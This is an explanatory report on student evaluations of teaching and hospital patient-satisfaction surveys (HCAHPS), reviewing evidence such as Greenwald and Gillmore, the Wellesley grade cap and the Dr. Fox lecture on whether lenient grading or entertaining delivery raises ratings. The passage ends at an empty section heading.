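# Student Evaluations of Teaching and Patient Satisfaction Scores: What Professionals Do When They Are Judged by Approval

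## How do student and patient ratings work, and how could they be gamed?

A student evaluation of teaching is a questionnaire in which students rate a course or its teacher, usually near the end of term. The result is the teacher's teaching score. A patient satisfaction score is a doctor's or hospital's result on a survey of patients about their care. Universities use teaching scores to help decide whom to keep and promote, and the US government uses patient satisfaction scores to adjust what it pays hospitals. Both are examples of approval-optimized feedback, which rewards work for how highly raters judge it rather than for a direct measure of its results. Training AI models on human ratings is another example.

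If students like easy grades and patients like prescriptions, teachers and doctors could raise their ratings by grading leniently or prescribing more. How tempting this is depends a good deal on what the surveys cover and who uses the answers.

### Student evaluations of teaching

The United States has no national form for student evaluations, so universities write or buy their own. Most forms at the University of Washington ask students to rate four general items, which are the course as a whole, its content, the instructor's contribution and the instructor's effectiveness in teaching the subject. Students rate each from very poor (0) to excellent (5), and the university combines the answers into one median. More specific items follow. Those in the university's *CSE477 Questions for Course Evaluation*, written for one computing course, include course organization, the clarity of the instructor's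 voice and the use of examples.

Ohio State University's student evaluations have long used ten items. *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction* (Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto, 2007) describes them as covering preparation, attitude and perceived learning, among other things. One item is "I learned a great deal from this instructor", and the last is an overall rating (*SEI Reports for Promotion and Tenure Dossiers*, Ohio State University, 2025). Practice in Europe can be similar. At the University of Girona in Spain, students fill in an optional, anonymous online form each semester, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the teacher's overall performance was positive (Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues, 2025, *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*).

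These items mix reporting with judgment. A student can report whether the instructor spoke clearly, but has to judge whether the instructor taught the subject effectively, and may have first encountered the subject that term.

In fall 2014 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) emailed about 140,000 faculty members to ask how their institutions evaluate teaching. Vasey and Carroll summarized the 9,314 replies in the AAUP's *How Do We Evaluate Teaching?* Most evaluations took place in the last weeks of the semester, and some schools accepted them even after students had seen their grades. Students who answer earlier still know their midterm results. Respondents put the return rate at 80 percent or higher for paper forms completed in class, but at 20 to 40 percent for online forms completed outside it. When so few students answer, the score depends heavily on which ones do.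 The same caution applies to the AAUP's survey, since only about 7 percent of the faculty it emailed replied.

The instructor and the department chair or dean normally see the results. About a quarter of the AAUP's respondents said their institutions frequently made the results available to others.

Colleges use the scores in many decisions about teachers' careers. Linse (2017) lists annual reviews, merit raises, tenure (a permanent post), promotion, hiring and the reappointment of teachers who are not eligible for tenure. California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, keeps student evaluations in each teacher's personnel file, where the committees that recommend reappointment, tenure and promotion can read them (Salant, *Student evaluations shape faculty eligibility for tenure, promotion*, 2025). In 2010 Miller and Seldin surveyed about 400 deans of US liberal arts colleges for the AAUP.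 Of these, 94.2 percent said their colleges always used student ratings to evaluate teaching, and about 60 percent said they always used classroom visits.

Administrators tend to describe the score as one piece of evidence among several, as those at Baylor University did in The Baylor Lariat's *Faculty, administrators break down course evaluations effectiveness* (2026). Faculty members still act as if it can hurt them. After a winter storm closed the University of Mississippi for two weeks, its Faculty Senate asked the university to leave that semester's evaluations out of annual reviews, promotion and tenure, according to The Daily Mississippian's *Faculty senate calls for excluding spring 2026 student evaluations* (2026).

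The stakes are much higher for some teachers than for others, though. Many who commented in the AAUP's 2014 survey said that for teachers off the tenure track, evaluations matter only when the college decides whether to renew their contracts. A tenured professor may be able to ignore them. State auditors in Utah found one who had not looked at student evaluations "for some time" and whose institution approved the professor's review anyway, according to KSL's *Audit*, a local news report.

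### Patient surveys

HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps") is the standard US government survey of hospital patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, launched the survey in 2006 and first published results in 2008. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), hospitals or their contractors contact a random sample of adult inpatients by mail, phone or web between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge. The sample isn't limited to Medicare patients.

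CMS's *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024) has 32 questions, 22 of them about the stay itself. For most of those 22, patients choose never, sometimes, usually or always to report how often, for example, doctors listened carefully, staff kept the room clean, or help getting to the bathroom came as soon as they wanted it. Patients also rate the hospital overall from 0 to 10 and say whether they would recommend it. They do not judge whether the diagnosis was right. CMS has removed earlier questions about patients' pain.

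CMS adjusts the results for the survey method and for patient characteristics outside the hospital's control, then posts them on a public website four times a year. Hospitals with at least 100 completed surveys also get star ratings. In November 2026, CMS's *What's New* (2026) announced the first release to cover a full year of the current questionnaire, introduced in January 2025.

Hospital payments became tied to HCAHPS in two steps, according to CMS's *HCAHPS* page. From July 2007, most acute care hospitals had to collect and submit the data to get their full annual payment increase. A 2010 law then made payments depend on the scores themselves, beginning with patients discharged in October 2012. As CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* explains, CMS withholds a share of each participating hospital's inpatient payments and redistributes the money by performance, so a hospital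 may get back less than was withheld, the same amount, or more. The share is 2 percent of base payments, according to Johannes (2026) in *HCAHPS survey questions*, a guide from a survey software company. HCAHPS makes up a quarter of the performance score, so patients' answers help determine roughly half of one percent of a hospital's base payments, although the actual gain or loss depends on how other hospitals do.

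Under the rules in CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024), only the most favorable answer counts toward a hospital's payment. A hospital gains when a patient marks "always" instead of "usually", but not when a patient marks "usually" instead of "never". For fiscal years 2027 to 2029, six measures carry equal weight: communication with nurses, communication with doctors, communication about medicines, discharge information, cleanliness and quiet (combined), and the overall rating. On each measure, a hospital can earn points for beating the earlier national median or for improving on its own past score, whichever gives more.

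CMS designed the survey to compare hospitals. The questions refer to "doctors" in the plural, and the answers don't identify individual doctors. Hospitals still often base part of a physician's pay on patient ratings, the chief medical officer of a Maine hospital told KFF Health News in *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*. *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) describes employers tying compensation, bonuses, contract length and even continued employment to score targets.

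Other surveys focus more closely on the individual doctor. In CMS's *2025 CAHPS for MIPS Survey* (2025), which covers care outside the hospital, patients report how often "this provider" listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them over the past six months. Press Ganey, the best known of the private companies that sell surveys, covers patients HCAHPS leaves out, such as those who go home from the emergency department the same day. It gives each client a percentile rank among its clients. Percentiles are harsh when scores bunch near the top of the scale, because a small difference in the average can move a doctor a long way down the ranking. Half of all doctors must also rank in the bottom half, however good they are.

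In telemedicine, the rating follows the doctor's decision even more closely. After a video or phone visit, often with a doctor the patient has never met, the app prompts the patient for a rating of one to five stars. The company can match that rating to one doctor and one prescribing decision within minutes of the decision.

### Why ask the people served?

Students and patients see things that nobody else does. A department chair might sit in on one class a term, while the students attend all of them. Only the patient knows how long someone took to come when called. A committee that wanted to replace Cal Poly's questionnaire still held, in the Academic Senate's *Student Perceptions of Learning Experience Rationale and Broad Principles of Design*, that students are uniquely placed to report on their own experience. Some of what students and patients report also matters for its own sake, since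 a hospital ought to treat people with courtesy whether or not it makes them heal faster.

The other reason is that results are hard to measure. Ayllón and colleagues point out that student evaluations would have trivial value if there were a reliable measure of what a teacher produces. Such measures are rare because teaching has many products (exam performance, better writing, readiness for a job), and several show up only years later. Weinberg and colleagues add that the range of subjects in a university makes a common measure difficult. Colleges mostly don't try to measure results. In the 2010 survey of deans, 7.2 percent always followed up students over the long term and 2.2 percent always used students' exam performance.

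Health is also slow to measure, and a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths however well it treats them. But medicine has some direct measures, and CMS counts deaths, complications and costs in the same payment program as HCAHPS. A hospital that pleased its patients while harming them could therefore lose money on those measures. Teachers' ratings usually aren't balanced by a direct measure of how much their students learned.

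### From approval to harm

Responding to a survey isn't gaming in itself. A lecturer who reads the forms and starts explaining things more clearly has done exactly what the university hoped for. The worrying story needs four separate claims to hold:

1. Raters reward the wrong thing. Students give higher scores for something other than help in learning, or patients for something other than good care.
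2. The teachers and doctors know this, or at least believe it.
3. They change what they do as a result, for instance by grading more easily or prescribing a drug that the patient doesn't need.
4. Students or patients end up worse off.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Students might give higher ratings for easy grades, but their teachers might still refuse to grade easily. If a teacher raised every grade by half a letter and otherwise taught as before, the damage to learning could be small, though the grades would be less informative to employers.

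Andrew Kolodny, who leads a group that campaigns against careless opioid prescribing, argued to KFF Health News that many doctors think painkillers raise their scores, and that this adds pressure to prescribe even if they are mistaken. If he is right, a mistaken belief about the scores could harm patients, and correcting it might help more than rewriting the survey.

Rater bias is a systematic error in judgment in which raters predictably reward something other than the quality in question. Random moodiness mostly averages out over enough forms, but bias remains however many people answer. What counts as an error needs careful definition. Ayllón and colleagues, writing about gender, distinguish between giving men and women different ratings for identical behavior, for identical results, and for different results of equal value to society.

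Goodhart's law, in its usual short form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about targets in monetary policy. A teaching score might track good teaching fairly well while nobody's job depends on it, but less well once someone's job does, because teachers then have a reason to look for easier ways to raise it than teaching better.

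A biased score can do harm even if nobody games it. Suppose a college employs twenty lecturers on yearly contracts and drops the two with the lowest student ratings each year, and students rate lenient graders higher. Even if no lecturer changes how they grade, after five years most of the strict graders will be gone and the department will grade more leniently than before. This selection requires only a biased score and an employer who acts on it. It can also work against people for traits they cannot change, such as gender. Appeals to professional integrity won't stop it, because nobody has behaved badly.

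### Reading the evidence

Studies of these questions often report effect sizes in standard deviations, a measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. In a sample report from Ohio State University, one instructor averages 4.74 on the overall item. The comparison group averages 4.34 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so the instructor is about 0.4 standard deviations above the group's average. The two-thirds rule is only a rough guide here, because one standard deviation above the group's average would be 5.32 and the scale stops at 5.

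It is harder to tell whether higher grades cause higher ratings, because a correlation between them could have several explanations. The higher grades may have led students to rate the teacher more highly. Good teaching could also have raised both, by helping students earn better grades and making them grateful. Or the class may have been unusually keen from the start.

The best way to test whether grades or treatment affect ratings is a trial that assigns them at random, but universities and hospitals seldom allow this. The next best is a natural experiment, in which a change or rule outside the researcher's control sorts people almost as a random trial would. One example is a university that assigns students to sections of a course by lottery. Score-based hospital payment, which began in October 2012, is a rougher example because it left out some hospitals, including small rural ones. A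 researcher can compare the hospitals it covered with those it left out, before and after that date, but must assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

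## Do easier grades raise teaching scores?

Classes that expect higher grades give their teachers higher scores. Kenneth Feldman reviewed the research in 2007 and found this pattern in almost every study, usually with a correlation between 0.10 and 0.30, according to *Teaching, Learning, and Achievement* (Ancell and Wu, 2017), a study of ratings at the University of Oregon. That is a modest link, since correlations can run from −1 to 1. Defenders and critics of student ratings agree that the link exists but disagree about its cause.

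Critics suspect that students give higher ratings to lenient graders. Defenders usually attribute the link between grades and ratings to good teaching or keen students, either of which could raise both. If the defenders are right, teachers would not improve their ratings just by giving higher grades.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If good teaching produces the link, it should appear between classes but not among students in the same class, who all had the same teacher. If keen students produce it, it should mostly disappear when a researcher compares one student's ratings of several courses, unless the student is much keener on some subjects than on others. When a college orders teachers to grade lower, the teachers' scores should fall only if students care about the grades themselves.

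### Five theories and four patterns

*Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings* (Greenwald and Gillmore, 1997), the best-known attempt to separate these explanations, came from the University of Washington. It used ratings from three terms of the 1993–94 academic year, with at least 200 courses in each term. The instructors had volunteered to try a new form, which also asked about expected grades and workload. Across classes, the link between expected grades and ratings averaged 0.45, well above Feldman's usual range.

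Greenwald and Gillmore split the explanations for the link between grades and ratings into five theories. The first was better teaching, and the next two were students' motivation, either to study in general or for the particular course. In the last two, grades themselves affected ratings. Under the attribution theory, people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, so a student with a low grade concludes that the teaching was poor. Under the leniency theory, a high grade works like praise, and the student likes the teacher in return.

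They then looked for patterns on which the theories disagreed, and found four:

- Students who expected higher grades than their classmates also gave higher ratings. Better teaching cannot easily explain this, because the classmates had the same teacher.
- Ratings depended mostly on how the expected grade compared with the student's average in other courses. The grade itself added very little. A B pleases a student who usually gets Cs and disappoints one who usually gets As, and a general love of studying doesn't account for that.
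- Within a class, students who expected higher grades also gave higher marks to the instructor's handwriting, the audibility of the instructor's voice and the classroom equipment. This came from 66 courses and about 1,600 students.
- Students reported doing less work in classes where they expected higher grades. If high grades came from keen students or inspiring teachers, those classes should have worked at least as hard as the others. Strict graders, on the other hand, might push students to work harder just to avoid a very low grade.

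| Theory | Link within a class | Relative grade matters more | Grades affect handwriting, voice and equipment ratings | High-grading classes work less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | No | No | No | No |
| Students keen in general | Yes | No | No | No |
| Students keen on this course | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Leniency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

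Leniency was the only explanation that fit all four. Greenwald and Gillmore estimated that an instructor whose grades rose from one standard deviation below the university average to one above could expect to move from about the 31st percentile of ratings to the 69th. They thought that the ratings also contain real information about teaching, and that universities should correct them for grades rather than drop them.

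The handwriting result is more mixed than the table suggests. Within a class, students who expected higher grades rated the handwriting more favorably, but classes with higher expected grades did not rate it more favorably than other classes. If lenient grading puts a whole class in a good mood, that mood should have raised the class's handwriting ratings too. With only 66 courses, though, the comparison between classes could have missed a small effect.

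### The defense of the ratings

Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche, of the University of Western Sydney, replied in the same issue of *American Psychologist*. They objected that Greenwald and Gillmore had inferred a cause from correlations, and that students may expect high grades because they have learned a lot rather than because their teacher is lenient. They also considered comparisons within a class irrelevant, because leniency is a difference between teachers. Greenwald and Gillmore answered that leniency still best explained all the patterns together. They doubted that ratings data could measure leniency directly, and believed that experiments were the best way to study it. Marsh and Roche were due to debate the question publicly the next year, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers to debate value of student evaluations in San Diego* (1998).

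The objection about comparisons within a class is a good one. Weinberg and colleagues, who do not defend the ratings, point out that such comparisons show whether the top students in a class give higher ratings than the bottom ones, not whether lenient teachers get higher ratings than strict ones. A teacher may also suit some students better than others, and those students would then learn more, earn higher grades and give higher ratings without any bias.

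The workload pattern does come from comparing classes, but differences between subjects could explain it. In a University of Washington news release, Greenwald described science and math instructors as teaching tough courses, grading low and demanding hard work. If physics classes take more hours than sociology classes and also have lower grades, the workload pattern would appear even if no student gave higher ratings for lenient grading.

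In 1992, Marsh and Michael Dunkin wrote that some leniency effect might exist, but they thought it was too small to matter in practice. Later studies seemed to support this view. Marsh and Roche in 2000 and John Centra in 2003 found no significant effect of grades on ratings after controlling for other factors, and the estimates were around zero, as Johnson (2021) recounts in *Exploiting a Grading Policy Shift as an Instrument*.

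Results of this kind depend heavily on which variables the researcher controls for. For example, if students judge how much they learned by their grades, controlling for self-reported learning removes part of the effect of grades on teaching scores.

### Separating grades from learning

Teachers are supposed to give higher grades to students who have learned more, so a researcher who compares ratings with only grades or only learning may mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Many of the studies that defenders relied on compared sections of one course that shared a syllabus and an exam. In those courses, students who learned more got higher grades almost automatically, so researchers could not tell whether students were rewarding teachers for the learning or for the grades.

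Weinberg and colleagues needed a measure of learning that was separate from the current grade, and they found one in the grades that students earned later. They had records of nearly 50,000 enrollments in almost 400 economics classes at Ohio State between 1995 and 2004. Their method had three steps:

1. Calculate the average grade in each class, adjusting for differences between students, such as test scores and high school rank.
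2. Estimate how much each class learned from its students' grades in later economics courses, adjusting for the same differences and for how strictly the later teachers graded.
3. Estimate how the class's rating depends on both at once.

The third step uses an equation of this form, where *s* stands for a class:

$$\text{rating}_s = a \times \text{learning}_s + b \times \text{grades}_s + \text{other factors}_s$$

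The number *a* measures how much students reward learning when grades are equal, and *b* measures how much they reward grades when learning is equal. If the defenders were right, *a* should be clearly positive and *b* close to zero.

In introductory microeconomics, Weinberg and colleagues found that learning and grades each predicted ratings when analyzed separately. When the analysis included both, grades still predicted ratings, but the effect of learning was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the full set of controls, a rise of one standard deviation in a class's grades was associated with a rise of over a quarter of a standard deviation in its rating. Results were similar in the other two courses they studied.

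They tested whether the learning measure was mostly noise by splitting each class in half at random and checking whether the two halves did similarly well later on. Depending on the course, between 46 and 83 percent of the variation between classes was real. That is decent, but this much noise would still make learning seem to matter less to students than it does.

The most likely explanation is that students don't know how much they have learned. The item "I learned a great deal from this instructor" tracked the learning measure no better than the other items did. When the researchers presented the work to about 30 economics undergraduates, the students said they often estimate their learning from the grade they expect.

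Weinberg and colleagues also considered whether weaker students might seek out popular teachers, which would make those teachers look less effective than they are. They repeated the analysis with students who took the course in their first fall of college and presumably knew little about the instructors. The results were similar, though less precise. The grades a teacher had given in the previous offering of the course made no difference to ratings, so students seemed to respond to their current grades rather than to the teacher's reputation as an easy grader.

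Later economics grades don't capture everything worth learning, and teachers didn't assign grades at random. Weinberg and colleagues note that this could mislead them because teachers who expect bad ratings may punish the class with a harder exam. It is at least as plausible that these teachers grade easily to protect themselves, which would make lenient grading look less effective at raising ratings than it is.

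### What happens when someone changes the grades

Greenwald and Gillmore cite five studies from 1972 to 1983 in which researchers changed grades in real classrooms without changing the teaching, and found that ratings changed in response. Marsh and Dunkin thought the effects were weak and inconsistent. They also noted that some of the experiments had given students a different grade from the one they had been led to expect, or had held classmates to different standards. Those students may have been angry about unfair treatment rather than low grades. Holmes (1972), one of the five experiments, supports that reading. It found that ratings depended less on the grade itself than on the gap between the grade students thought they deserved and the one they got.

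A grading policy at Wellesley, a women's liberal arts college in Massachusetts, later provided a natural experiment. From fall 2004, the college told teachers that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, or B+. Departments such as chemistry, mathematics and economics already graded below that, while English, Spanish and most of the other humanities and social sciences had to lower their grades. In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) compared the two groups of departments before and after the change.

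Average grades in the departments that had to adjust fell by about 0.17 points, or a sixth of a letter grade, relative to the other departments. Teachers mostly gave fewer As rather than more very low grades. Ratings in those departments then fell by 0.11 from an average of 3.41 on a four-point scale. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor dropped by 5 percentage points from about 61 percent, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5 percent to just over 7 percent.

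This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the policy shouldn't have made humanities professors worse at teaching in 2004 or their students less keen. Nearly all students filled in the form, because Wellesley delayed the grades of those who didn't. A change in who answered therefore can't explain the result either.

Two doubts remain about the size of the effect. Wellesley's students knew about the policy, and some may have taken out their annoyance with it on their professors. The study also measured how much a teacher's ratings fall when grades are cut, and students may mind losing grades more than they appreciate gaining them. If a professor raised grades by a sixth of a letter, their ratings might rise by less than 0.11.

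The first of these problems is smaller at Utah State University's business school, because the administration told professors about a new grading policy but did not announce it to students. From the start of 2014, the school suggested maximum average grades of 2.8 in lower-division courses and 3.2 in upper-division ones. Johnson found in a master's thesis that the share of lower-division classes above the cap fell from 61 to 38 percent. Upper-division teachers largely ignored the suggestion.

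Johnson used the policy as an instrumental variable, isolating the part of the change in grades that came from the policy and measuring how ratings changed with that part alone. By this estimate, a grade one full letter higher in lower-division courses raised the teacher's rating by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale. An ordinary comparison of grades and ratings gave a difference of only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

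The Utah State estimate is much less reliable than Wellesley's. It relies on 118 lower-division classes and a fairly small shift in grades, and one of the more precise versions is consistent with an effect of about 0.3 to 1.3 points per letter grade. It is also essentially a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that lowered ratings in 2014 would look like an effect of grades. Johnson checked that teachers already below the cap had not changed their grading, but did not run the more useful test of whether their ratings had changed.

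### Is it leniency that students reward?

The most detailed recent work suggests that students are roughly as pleased with an A earned through hard work as with one from an easy grader. In *Students' Grade Satisfaction Influences Evaluations of Teaching*, Kogan, Genetin and colleagues analyzed 19,000 evaluations from 700 course sections at a large public university. Because they had data on individual students, they could compare students who took the same course with the same teacher. They could also compare one student's ratings of different courses, which controls for how keen the student is in general.

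Kogan and colleagues concluded that teaching quality, workload, strict grading and students' choice of courses could not explain the link between grades and ratings. Students gave higher ratings when they were satisfied with their grades, whatever had produced those grades. In a randomized trial, the researchers also reminded students to concentrate on teaching and learning, and told them that the ratings mattered for instructors' careers, but the link remained as strong as before. This suggests that students were not merely being careless, since a reminder should then have weakened the link at least a little.

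So "leniency" is too narrow a name for the effect, and Marsh and Roche were right that expected grades and leniency are different things. But this does little to defend the ratings, because if students reward satisfying grades whatever their cause, they will reward lenient ones too.

Garrouste and Le Saout (2019), in *Good teaching and good grades. Can you buy pedagogy?*, tested rival explanations for the link between grades and ratings at a selective French school of statistics and economics. In many courses, the teacher usually graded the final exam while teaching assistants graded the coursework. If good teaching or keen students explained the link, both sets of marks should have predicted the teacher's rating, but only the exam marks did. One extra mark out of 20 in the class average was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 points on a four-point rating of the teacher, which Garrouste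 and Le Saout consider small.

Garrouste and Le Saout also knew the date of each evaluation. Ratings dropped after the exam and rose once the grades were out, although the teaching was over by then. Because the forms were anonymous, they could not rule out that different kinds of students answered at different times, and the decline seems to have started slightly before the exam. They also could not tell whether students were rewarding the teacher for a good grade or inferring from it that the teaching was good.

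Students can respond to grades only if they have some idea what those grades will be. *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation* (Lin, 2015) compared two groups of microeconomics students with the same instructor. The 85 students in the fall had only a final exam, while the 90 in the spring also had two midterms. Both groups rated the instructor just before the final. Grades were significantly linked to ratings only in the group that had already seen midterm results. The study is small, and Lin used a different statistical method for each group, so the contrast is suggestive at best, though it fits the French evidence on timing.

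### How many points could a teacher buy?

*Can professors buy better evaluation with lenient grading?* (Berezvai, Lukáts and Molontay, 2020) provides the most direct estimate since 2020. It uses four years of data from two leading Hungarian universities, BME and Corvinus, where students fill in the survey after learning their final grades. Raising a student's grade by one full step raised their rating of the instructor by about 0.2 to 0.4 points.

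The table below converts the main results to the same change in grades, a rise of a third of a letter grade in the class average, such as from B+ to A−. It also converts Wellesley's four-point rating scale to a five-point scale. The conversions are rough and assume that the effect is proportional to the change in grades.

| Study | Source of the difference in grades | Rating points per full grade | Rating points per third of a grade |
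|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | Differences between classes, with learning held equal | About 0.4 | About 0.1 |
| Berezvai and colleagues | Differences between students and classes | 0.2 to 0.4 | About 0.1, on the universities' own scale |
| Butcher and colleagues | Required cap on average grades | About 0.6, on a four-point scale | About 0.3 |
| Johnson | Suggested cap on average grades | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

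A teacher who raised the average grade by a third of a letter could therefore expect to gain about 0.1 to 0.3 points out of five. The studies of grade caps give the higher figures. They are better at isolating cause, but they measure how much scores fall when grades are cut, and the Utah State estimate is very imprecise. For raising grades, the best guess seems to be the middle of the range or a little below.

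Even a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 can noticeably change a teacher's rank, because teachers' scores lie close together. At Utah State the standard deviation of the teacher rating was 0.46. If ratings followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, a gain of 0.1 would move an average teacher to about the 59th percentile and a gain of 0.3 to about the 74th. That won't make a bad teacher look excellent, but it could easily matter to a lecturer near the cutoff for contract renewal.

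A teacher whose classes already average A− has little room to raise scores by giving higher grades, whereas a strict grader has plenty. The University of Washington adjusts scores for relative grades, lowering them for classes that expect unusually good grades and raising them for classes that don't. The adjustments in its published table span about half a point from one end to the other.

The gain from easier grading probably also depends on how colleagues grade. Greenwald and Gillmore found that students mostly compare a grade with their grades in other courses, so if every teacher raised grades by the same amount, nobody's score should rise much. Evidence from South Korea fits this. Joonmo Cho, of Sungkyunkwan University, and co-authors studied ratings during the pandemic, when grades rose. Students with low grades still marked their lecturers down, according to Times Higher Education's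 *Low-scoring students penalise lecturers despite grade inflation*.

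## Do entertaining lessons raise scores without more learning?

A teacher who doesn't want to grade more leniently could still try to raise scores with more jokes, smoother delivery or even snacks. This is harder to assess than lenient grading, because a lively teacher may hold students' attention and so teach them more. Higher scores for entertaining teachers are evidence of rater bias only if someone has also measured what the students learned.

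### The Dr. Fox lecture

The most famous study of the question did not measure learning. Improbable Research's *The legendary Dr Fox lecture* (2011) recounts that in 1970 the psychiatry department of the University of Southern California's medical school held its annual continuing education conference at Lake Tahoe. The organizers introduced one speaker, Dr. Myron L. Fox, as an authority on the mathematics of human behavior. Fox lectured for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and then took part in a half-hour discussion.

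Fox was an actor giving a nonsense lecture. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had taken a popular science article about game theory and filled it with ambiguities, invented terms, faulty reasoning and contradictions, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the study and later research. The actor gestured a lot, joked and brought up irrelevant topics.

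The researchers later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups, which brought the total audience to 55. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the original paper, lists 11 people at a teacher training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course.

Everyone filled in a short questionnaire. Most said that Fox seemed interested in the subject, used enough examples, organized the material well and made it interesting. More than 90 percent said he had stimulated their thinking, according to David Walker's *Editorial* in the journal *ergo*. Armstrong (1980) adds that nobody realized the lecture was nonsense. Naftulin and colleagues, who published the study in 1973, argued that students who feel satisfied with their learning may have little more than an illusion of having learned.

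The study can't support that conclusion. No comparison group heard the same actor give a sensible lecture, or a dull speaker give the nonsense one, so there is no way to tell how much the performance added to the ratings. The study also didn't test learning, and its questionnaire had no question about whether people had learned anything. Ware himself conceded a year later that it was therefore impossible to know whether there had been an illusion.

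It was also easy for Fox to do well on the questions. A listener could honestly say that he seemed interested in the subject and used plenty of examples. Although the listeners were professionals, game theory was not their field. One of them commented that the presentation was "too intellectual", which may mean that this listener had not followed it.

### Separating delivery from content

Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, fixed most of these problems. They had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Three were expressive, with a lot of enthusiasm, humor and warmth, and three were flat. Each style had versions with 26, 14 and 4 teaching points. In the versions with fewer points, they filled the time with unrelated examples, short stories and previews of the lecture.

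The researchers randomly divided three classes at Southern Illinois University into groups and showed each group one video, without introducing the lecturer. Students then filled in an 18-item rating form and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The results cover 207 students.

| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
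| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Expressive delivery raised ratings by about 17 points on average, or roughly 1.3 standard deviations. It also raised test scores by about 2.4 questions, or 0.7 standard deviations, so at least part of the higher rating may have been fair.

The evidence of bias comes from the three expressive lectures. Students who saw the version with 4 teaching points got three fewer questions right than those who saw the version with 26, yet they rated it almost as highly, and the small gap in ratings could be chance. When the delivery was flat, students did notice missing content, and their average rating was 13 points lower for the lecture with 14 teaching points than for the one with 26.

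Ware and Williams also tested delivery against content at the extremes by comparing the expressive lecture with 4 teaching points to the flat one with 26. The ratings did not differ significantly. Both groups averaged 9.5 on the test, so it isn't clear that the students were wrong to rate the two lectures about equally.

The test scores are also an imperfect measure of what students learned from the lecture. Students who saw a lecture with only 4 teaching points can't have heard the answers to most of the questions, so they must have guessed many or known them already. Ware and Williams acknowledged that the expressive lecturer might have made students try harder on the test rather than learn more.

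Over the next few years, researchers made the experiment more like a real course. Strømsø describes several versions:

- Williams and Ware paid students for correct answers. Expressive delivery then made no difference to test scores, but the expressive lecturer still got good ratings whatever the content. Perhaps students with their own reason to pay attention didn't need a lively speaker to keep them listening.
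- Perry, Abrami and Leventhal replaced the actor with a professor who lectured on the students' own subject, and gave the students a week with relevant reading. Expressive delivery raised ratings regardless of content in only one of four groups.
- Meier and Feldhusen told some students that their ratings would affect the lecturer's promotion, and others that the ratings were just feedback. The stated purpose made no difference, much as reminding students about instructors' careers made no difference in the trial by Kogan and colleagues.

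In 1982 Abrami, Leventhal and Perry combined 12 experiments of this kind. Expressive delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content. They warned that the experiments had compared extremes, and that most real lecturers fall in between.

How much bias there is may depend on what the form asks. In 1982, Ware and Herbert Marsh, who later defended student ratings against Greenwald and Gillmore, reanalyzed the early experiments. They split the overall score into at least five parts and found that expressive delivery mainly raised ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, as it should, while content raised ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. On this view, students can tell a lively lecturer from a knowledgeable one, and the bias comes from combining their answers into one score. But Meier and Feldhusen also scored separate aspects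 of the teaching, and expressive delivery raised every one of them. Content affected only the rating of how well the lecturer explained things. Separate questions probably reduce the bias but are unlikely to remove it.

### Did the audience think it had learned?

Four decades after the original study, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the same film to several groups of university students for *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. Fox again got favorable ratings on the original questionnaire. Peer and Babad then tried to remove the effect. They reversed the wording of the questions, in case people tend to agree with whatever a form says, and warned some students about that tendency. They also dropped the introduction of Fox as a world expert, and showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. None of these changes made a difference, according to Kurtz (2014) in *Reevaluating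 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*.

Peer and Babad also asked students whether they had learned anything, which the 1973 study had not done. Most said no. Students who knew some game theory said the content was meaningless, although they had found Fox engaging. Peer and Babad concluded that the lecture had entertained students without fooling them.

That is a bit too strong. Strømsø points out that about 30 percent of the students did think they had learned something. A nonsense lecture is also an easy case, because students only have to notice that they have learned nothing. It must be much harder for them to notice that they have learned less than they think from a sensible lecture.

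The result doesn't justify relying on the ratings, either. Most of these students knew they had learned nothing and still rated Fox favorably, because the original questions were mostly about other things. A university that based promotions on such questions could promote a lecturer like Fox even if his students knew they had learned nothing from him.

Few of the academics who cite the lecture seem to have watched it. Kurtz reports that an earlier researcher wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper, and that only 5 of the 48 who replied had seen the film. Babad had also cited the paper before seeing the film, and watching it led to the new study.

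### Smooth delivery and confidence

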